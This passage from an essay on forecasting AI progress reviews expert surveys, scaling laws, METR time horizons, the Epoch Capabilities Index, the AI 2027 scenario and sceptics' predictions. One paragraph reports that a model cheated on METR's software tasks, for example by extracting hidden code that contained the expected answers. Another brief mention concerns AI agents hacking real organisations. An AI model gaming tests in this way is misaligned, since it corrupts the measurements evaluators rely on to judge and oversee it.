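The comparison between experts and non-experts is invalid. Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI. She pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Its "expert authority" column described how the forecaster had reached the date. The 62 predictions with this label came from experts who relied on intuition without giving further reasons, and apparently also from non-experts who relied on experts' opinions. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

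An AI researcher who argued from a model could therefore count as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was classed as a non-expert, and Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist whom Minsky accused of misquoting him, was classed as an expert. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good were in both groups because the database held several predictions by each.

Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions based on expert intuition looked much like other predictions. This did not surprise Grace, because Kurzweil gives much the same date whether or not he mentions hardware trends.

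Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still quote the original claim, ten years after Grace's correction, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation. Language models drafted most of the review, and the team then checked every reference. Checking the quotation against the 2012 paper would not have exposed the mistake, which is in the data behind the quoted words.

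### The same predictions, regrouped

AI Impacts sorted the forecasters in an edited version of the database into four groups by occupation: people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with abilities as broad as a person's; other AI researchers, who mostly work on narrower problems; futurists; and everyone else. For each prediction, it recorded the first year in which the forecaster seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. Armstrong separately recalculated how far in the future each group's predicted dates were.

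| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share 10–25 years ahead | Share over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The median date predicted by AGI researchers was 68 years earlier than the median from people outside these fields, so at least one of the two is wrong by 34 years or more. It was also 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. That gap was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and at least sixty among the least optimistic.

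Armstrong's percentages show that it is mainly AGI researchers and futurists who tend to predict machine intelligence in around twenty years. Only about a quarter of other AI researchers' predictions fall in that range. These figures are rough because some of the groups were very small and the predictions were made over a period of at least twelve years.

### Who enters the field and who speaks up

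Predicted dates can differ between professions even when their members are equally informed, because people's expectations can influence which profession they choose. Suppose a hundred students know equally little about AI, and their guesses for its arrival are spread evenly between 2030 and 2130. If the twenty with the earliest dates become AGI researchers, the median date in that profession will be 2040, although the median for all hundred students is 2080.

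*Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to Bostrom's book, observes that AGI researchers' predictions look like the more optimistic half of AI researchers' predictions generally. Selection would produce this pattern if people who are optimistic about AGI are more likely to work on it. Real knowledge would also produce it, because if AGI research is promising, the people doing it should be the first to notice. The dates cannot show which explanation is right.

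Public statements also tend to give earlier dates because sceptics have less reason to publish forecasts. In a check that the reading guide describes as very cursory, surveys of similar people gave dates 0 to 23 years later than public statements did. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this bias makes public statements early by less than a decade, and that studying groups selected for optimism shifts the median by about two decades.

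AI researchers may also face some pressure in the opposite direction. Nils Nilsson, who researched AI at Stanford, suggested that his colleagues remembered the field's failed predictions and protected their reputations by concentrating on modest goals.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Surveys can include people who would never publish a date, although those people can still choose not to reply. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom report a survey they sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided terms such as "singularity" that might have linked the questionnaire to a particular school of thought. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a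 machine, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They also gave the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of its arrival.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance of far surpassing humans within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
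| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |

All figures are group medians. The first group is the closest to a sample of philosophers. Its members mostly did no technical work and were often critical of large claims about AI, and Dreyfus had been a keynote speaker at their conference. Yet their 50% date was only two years earlier than the most cited AI authors' date. The AGI researchers were again the most optimistic, but the gap was about ten years, compared with 18 in the public statements. They disagreed with the other groups much more about what would happen afterwards.

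Predicted dates varied far more within each group than between groups. The standard deviation of the 50% date was between 110 and 200 years in every group, partly because a few people chose dates many centuries away. Sarma and colleagues similarly observe that people with the same training and employer often draw very different conclusions about the present from the same data.

Three of the four groups gave median dates of 2048 or later, but the combined median, which writers often quote as the view of AI experts, was 2040. The AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies, which moved the combined median towards their date. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences whose participants made up the two groups with the highest response rates.

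Two earlier polls differed much more. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41% of 123 voters said that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. At an AGI conference in 2009, 21 attendees gave a median date of 2045 for a machine that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The two polls used different questions and had different audiences.

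### Four surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, so its samples don't rely on a single camp. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. Other respondents instead estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

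AI Impacts fits a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The year when the average reaches 50% is the figure most people quote as the survey's median.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Years ahead | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

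The predicted date for every task barely changed in six years, then moved 12 years earlier in little more than one. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used almost the same questions as the previous survey, so wording cannot explain the change. The sample grew from two conferences to six publication venues, which might explain part of it. But OpenAI also released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, and many respondents had probably changed their minds.

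Sarma and colleagues leave open whether the 2047 date is just another prediction that AI is about two decades away. The earlier surveys are evidence against this. If researchers always said twenty years, they would have given 2036 in 2016, but they gave 2061. In the eight years since, their date has moved 19 years earlier.

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, 21 months after respondents gave their answers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake.

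The survey's sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. That could make its date later than the profession as a whole would predict. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found that those in universities were more sceptical of explosive progress than those in the companies. A computer scientist's employer may therefore affect the forecast, although people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join an AI company.

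### How wording and region change the answer

An occupation consists of tasks, so the predicted date for machines being able to do every occupation should be no later than the date for every task. In all four surveys it was between 56 and 105 years later. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupation question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts told respondents to consider only whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large.

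The 2016 respondents were also inconsistent about their own profession. They expected machines to be able to do every task by 2061, but not to be able to replace AI researchers until about 2104. They may have pictured an occupation as a person with years of experience, and "every task" as a list that engineers can work through.

Smaller changes to the question can also shift the predicted date by 10 to 15 years, according to Sarma and colleagues, even when the definition of machine intelligence stays the same. For example, AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50% and others for the chance by a given year. In a mini-survey that the reading guide describes, Robin Hanson instead asked researchers how far their own part of AI had come towards human ability in the past twenty years. Most said 10% of the way or less. At that pace, reaching human ability would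 take 200 years or more in total, far longer than AI researchers predict when asked for a date.

Surveys are also hard to compare because they define machine intelligence differently. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach Müller and Bostrom's wording, doing most jobs as well as a typical person, to the AI Impacts results, which used the much harder target of beating people at everything. An October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers used an even easier target, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. This was a small online poll, and 52% of the researchers said reaching AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough.

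In the 2016 survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who studied in North America. Both groups published at the same conferences, but the gap between them was more than twice the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the public statements. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference.

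### Milestones that have fallen due

The 2016 respondents also forecast 32 narrower milestones, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to test their accuracy. In March 2023 Patrick Levermore, of the think tank Rethink Priorities, scored the median forecasts. He judged that the respondents had expected nine milestones by then and that ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have earned by assigning a 50% chance to every milestone.

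Levermore then tested whether the respondents' forecasts were too early or too late overall. Making every forecast 1.5 times as distant worsened the score to 0.26, and bringing every forecast closer by the same factor worsened it to 0.29. The respondents therefore had the general pace about right, though they were much worse at predicting the order of the milestones. Several milestones were loosely worded, so Levermore had to decide whether they had happened.

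The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the survey, including its long-range answers, for the magazine *Asterisk* later in 2023. The large gap in those answers between the dates predicted for tasks and for occupations is a reason to distrust any single date.

Since those reviews, the predicted dates for more of the milestones have passed, and AI has reached at least one milestone much earlier than respondents expected. The table lists eight of the 32 milestones, with the year by which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of AI reaching each one.

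| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met on time |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Arguably met in 2019, when a program beat professionals at six-player poker |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | 2022 | Not clearly met; a program outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 |
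| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not met on time; robots were still slower in 2025 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Met by about 2023 for widely spoken languages |
| Write simple algorithms in the Python language | 2024 | Met in 2021 |
| Write a high-school essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Met by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Met in 2025 |

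The respondents were too optimistic about laundry, which needs a robot with dexterous hands, and too cautious about writing and programming. They were off by only a few years on most milestones they expected within ten years.

Their forecasts were far less accurate for the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, on which the best student had scored 90. The median forecast was therefore 25 years too late. In 2016 these respondents had expected machines to succeed at the Putnam only 11 years before machines could do every task.

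## Forecasting AI from scaling laws and capability trends

The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted that AI would succeed at the Putnam mathematics competition 25 years later than it did, and they had no measured trend in machine mathematics to extend. Forecasters now have two kinds of trend, scaling laws and capability trends. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a neural network's error from its size, training data or training computation. A capability trend tracks the best AI systems' test results over time.

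Scaling laws have predicted neural networks' error very accurately, but a network's error is a poor guide to which tasks it can do. Capability trends track performance on tasks directly. Some forecasts based on these trends predicted advances too late and others too early, mostly by months or a few years. The dates given in the boldest forecasts have not yet arrived.

### How a scaling law works

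Researchers forecast a large network's error by first training a series of small ones. For language models, the usual measure of error is the loss. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.83 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2.83), or 6%.

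The researchers then plot loss against size, with both axes logarithmic. If the points lie on a straight line, a power law fits them:

L(N) = (K/N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants researchers fit to the points. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found an α of 0.076 and a K of 8.8 × 10¹³, using models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters.

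According to that formula, a model with 10 million parameters has a loss of 3.37 and one with 100 million has a loss of 2.83. A forecaster who had only those two measurements could recover the exponent, since log₁₀(3.37/2.83) is 0.076. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84. Two more tenfold increases, to 10 billion parameters, reduce the loss to 2.83 × 0.84², or about 2.0, and raise the typical probability of the correct token from 6% to about 14%.

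The formula contains no dates, so to predict when a model will reach a given loss, a forecaster must also predict how much companies will spend on training. The line cannot continue forever, because it would eventually reach a loss near zero, and nobody can predict every next word of a text.

### Physicists and the scaling laws

Researchers at Bell Labs fitted power laws to the errors of small neural networks as early as 1993. The first large study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), came from the Chinese company Baidu. It covered translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition, and in all four the error fell as a power of the amount of training data. The exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35. Theory had suggested 0.5 or more, and nobody could explain the difference. Joel Hestness had a doctorate in computer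 architecture, and his group wanted the curves partly to guide the design of computer systems.

Four of the ten researchers on OpenAI's 2020 study "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" had trained as physicists: Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Dario Amodei. They measured how loss depended on model size, data and computation, and some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's depth and width had little effect on loss within a wide range. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 later that year, the loss followed the predicted curve for another hundredfold increase in computation, with only small deviations.

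Kaplan and colleagues also used their formulas to advise developers how to spend a larger budget, and this advice was wrong. For ten times as much computation, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann, an applied mathematician, and his colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted

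L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 stands for the part of the text that no model can predict. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla, which the team trained with about the same computation, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for a predicted loss of 1.94. Chinchilla also did better on a broad test of knowledge, with 67.5% correct against Gopher's 60%.

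*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the disagreement between the two scaling laws mainly to Kaplan's team leaving some parameters out of its count and working with small models. Researchers at Epoch AI found in 2024 that some of the constants in Hoffmann's fit did not match his team's own data.

Physics training may have helped Kaplan's team choose what to plot, because physicists often look for a simple law that holds over many orders of magnitude and doesn't depend on most details of the system. But Hestness's group had already found the same kind of curve, and the method is the extrapolation engineers use, applied to a new quantity. Kaplan's team measured its exponents rather than deriving them from a law of nature, as Moore did with his doubling time. The team had an advantage over Moore, who had to wait a year for each new point, because it could train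 as many small models as it could afford.

*Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes that theorists took up scaling laws after the empirical work and could explain the power law but not why the error eventually levels off. In February 2026, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues wrote in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that still no existing theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model.

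Their own theory starts from two measurable properties of text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). The next token also becomes easier to predict with more context, and the gain still available beyond n tokens of context shrinks as n^(−γ). With D training tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√D, so the model can learn from context only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). The loss should then fall as D^(−γ/(2β)), which matched the curves of small models the team trained on two collections of text. This physicist's derivation came about eight years after Baidu's measurements, and nobody has yet used it to forecast a leading company's next model.

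### GPT-4's loss and the missing link to tasks

The method's clearest success came in 2023, when OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss. According to its technical report on GPT-4, the company fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the prediction shortly after the main training run began, without using any results from the run, and GPT-4's final loss fell almost exactly on the curve. By comparison, Moore's 1965 forecast covered a thousandfold increase and was off by a factor of two.

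However, OpenAI graded its own forecast and published the result only after it knew the forecast had succeeded. A company whose forecast had failed would have had less reason to publish.

A small fall in loss can produce a large change in what a model can do. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step it completes the task 60% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time. Steady progress on single steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability on the whole task. A forecaster cannot work out how reliable the model is at those steps from its average loss over all kinds of text.

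OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on part of a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The predictions were mostly accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Such forecasts can fail when a trend reverses, as happened on a test of judging whether a past bet was wise regardless of its outcome. Larger models had done steadily worse on this test until GPT-4 did better.

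Later research suggests that only a minority of tasks are predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. One cause, according to *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), is that different training texts can give models different abilities for the same amount of computation.

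Some newer methods add information that the simple formula leaves out. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) includes prompt length as well as training computation, and accurately predicts the scores of two versions of Meta's Llama 2. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained on the records of publicly available models. The network had an average error of 1.99% on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curve, and it also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. But it can only forecast scores on existing tests, and developers also want to know about abilities that nobody has thought to test.

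Loss is still a convenient measure of overall progress. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published data in November 2026 showing how its models' perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, had improved over time. It asked other companies to do the same and proposed using the measure to pace AI development.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks directly. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do each task and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to its successes and failures. A curve of this type is

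P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If b is 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that the first version tested 13 models on 170 tasks. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. METR projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

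The seven-month trend soon proved too slow. Starting from 59 minutes in February 2025, it gives 3.2 hours for February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, so even the low end exceeded the forecast. A doubling every four months, close to the pace since 2024, would have given 8 hours. At that pace, starting from 12 hours, AI would reach the one-month horizon around May 2027.

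Forecasters who had noticed the faster pace were still too cautious. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had written the 2020 report on training computation and now works at METR, forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. A model released two and a half months after the previous leader then reached 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she describes how quickly that result made her forecast look too low. *metr time horizons now 10x year* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computation on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026.

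By then METR's original tasks had become too easy. METR needs tasks that a system fails as well as tasks it passes to locate its horizon. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so above that length the estimate depends on a handful of results. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* began to carry a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

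The next measurement was less reliable because the model cheated. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored these runs.

The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024,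 so part of that gain may have been easier than it looked. The later rise to 12 hours was entirely above 30 minutes, so this problem does not apply to it.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer's screen. Time horizons in these areas also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed greatly from those for software.

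METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on tasks that a computer can check had continued exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

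METR's chart may be becoming a target, as Moore's law did. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI companies compete for the longest horizon and that investors study the chart closely. Companies could keep the trend going by training their models on tasks like METR's, even if the models don't improve as much at other work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index to avoid relying on one set of tasks. The index uses statistical methods from school testing, where a high score can reflect an able pupil or an easy exam. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using all the scores. Models that never took the same test can therefore be compared on one scale, provided that other models' scores link those tests.

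Forecasts from the index have held up well over the short time available. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year between April 2024 and December 2025. Extending that rate from GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, gives about 166 for September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month. Only the last nine months of this comparison test the forecast, because Epoch AI used the earlier scores to estimate the rate.

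The technology writer Ramez Naam explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR measured, about five points on the index corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At fifteen points a year, the horizon would therefore double every four months. Forecasters have used this rule to estimate horizons that METR cannot measure, and one estimate for the strongest current models is 30 to 40 hours.

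Progress at Anthropic may have broken the trend. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, which keeps its own version of the index. They estimated that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the rate rose from about 15 points a year to 29, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave a speed-up of 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

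The case for acceleration depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. The data from public models alone also fit an unchanged rate with a single jump at Mythos. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, so outsiders cannot check it. McCandlish, who co-led the 2020 scaling study and is now at Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

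Naam argues that both the index and the time horizon exaggerate what AI can do at work. In data from inside the companies, the 80% horizon on real research tasks is about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from the index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the index estimates are still three or four times as long as the measured horizons. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

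### Amodei on code

In March 2025 Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The deadlines passed in September 2025 and March 2026, and he was wrong on both for the software industry as a whole. Even at Google, AI was writing only about half of the code in early 2026.

Amodei's forecast was closer for his own company. *AI #149* (Zvi, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in late December 2025 that AI had written all 40,000 lines of code he had added in the previous thirty days. But Anthropic put the share of AI-written code across the company at just over 80% in May 2026, so on the most favourable reading Amodei was still at least eight months early. He appears to have foreseen what the tools could soon do but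 underestimated how long most programmers would take to hand over their work.

### AI 2027

The most detailed public forecast from capability trends is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI can do all programming by March 2027 and then speeds up AI research until machines far surpass people at the end of the year. Kokotajlo had studied philosophy and worked at OpenAI. His earlier forecast, a 2021 blog post describing the next five years of AI, attracted attention. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges nearly all of that post right, with some errors, such as expecting AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, three years later than it did. The blog's writer, Scott Alexander, was one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on AI 2027, so he was not a neutral judge.

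Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's five authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. By publication, Kokotajlo expected the events about a year later, and some of the other authors expected them later still.

In early 2026 AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a note from July 2026 raises this to about 75%. At 65%, fully automated programming would arrive around March 2028, a year later than in the scenario, and at 75% the delay would be about eight months.

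Scores for individual predictions varied widely around the average. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues grew faster than predicted, while the predicted effect of AI on the speed of research scored only 17%. In a reply on Second Thoughts, a co-author says the low score was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting point. The scenario came out before METR released a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and AI Futures Project concedes that its estimate for early 2025 was too high.

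The AI 2027 forecasters have since moved their dates later, then earlier. By January 2026 they expected AI to program autonomously in the early 2030s, according to Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*. In August Kokotajlo gave even odds that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would exist before 2029. Then METR published its study of Anthropic. If AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9 in the speed of progress, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the research staff in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given such rapid acceleration about a 4% chance, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

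A forecaster who extends exponential growth should pay close attention to the latest data, but moving a forecast date by three years after a single report shows how uncertain these dates are. The report also covers only one company and omits its main evidence. Zvi, who expects fast progress, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### What the sceptics predicted

When the sceptics give a date, they mostly forecast that something will not happen by then. Such forecasts are usually right over a single year, so they deserve less credit unless many people expected the opposite.

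Some people expected the opposite for 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several bold forecasts that failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI gave a 60% chance that one of the company's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward. None did in 2025. But in November 2026 Zvi reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof stands, McLaughlin's forecast was about a year early.

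Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of language models, has made some checkable forecasts. At the start of 2025 he predicted that no single system would manage more than four of ten tasks by the end of the year. The tasks came from his still-open bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, about what AI would do by the end of 2027. They include writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries, and no system had done either by the end of 2025. Marcus was probably right, though graders could disagree about some of the other tasks.

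In 2022 Marcus also offered to bet that AI would manage no more than two of five tasks by 2029. One was to convert mathematical proofs from ordinary writing into a form that a computer can check, which AI systems now do on a large scale. Another was to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. A third, working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, is still well beyond AI systems. Marcus can still win, but his margin is smaller than in 2022.

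Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, has mostly forecast what language models would never do. In a 2022 interview, he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. A year later, GPT-4 could answer questions about situations like this.

He has also given a general argument against systems that produce text one token at a time. If each step has a chance e of going wrong, the chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − e)^n. With a 1% chance of error per step, a system would complete 500 steps correctly only 0.7% of the time. The formula is correct if errors are independent and permanent. But models now complete software tasks that take people many hours, partly because they find and correct their mistakes, so not every error is permanent.

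LeCun's main dated forecast is from January 2025, when he said that something better would replace the current type of language model in three to five years, which makes 2028 the earliest deadline. If a new design does take over by then, he will have correctly forecast a change that no one could have predicted by extending present trends.

*My AI Predictions for 2027*, another sceptic's reply to AI 2027, predicts that nothing particularly scary will have happened by the end of 2027 and that AI will still not be meaningfully self-improving. The hacking incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into real organisations, already make the first prediction hard to defend. METR's findings at Anthropic count against the second, but the word "meaningfully" leaves room for argument.

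In the table, a forecast from either side counts as right if it correctly predicted whether the event would happen by the given date.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong; at least eight months early even at Anthropic |
| McLaughlin, 2025 | OpenAI model solves a Millennium Prize problem (60%) | End of 2025 | Did not happen; another company's model reportedly did so in 2026 |
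| AI 2027 authors, 2025 | AI can do all programming | March 2027 | Not due; 2025 ran at 65–75% of the predicted pace |
| METR, 2025 | One-month time horizon | Late 2028 to early 2031 | Not due; likely too late |
| Greenblatt | AI speeds up progress 1.15–1.3 times | End of 2026 | Too low, if METR's estimate of about 1.7 is right |
| LeCun, 2022 | Text-only models never learn that objects move with a table | Never | Wrong by 2023 |
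| Marcus, 2022 | AI manages at most two of five tasks | 2029 | Not due; at least one done |
| Marcus, 2025 | No system manages more than four of ten tasks | End of 2025 | Probably right |
| LeCun, 2025 | A new design replaces today's language models | 2028–2030 | Not due |

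## Studies that score professional groups against each other

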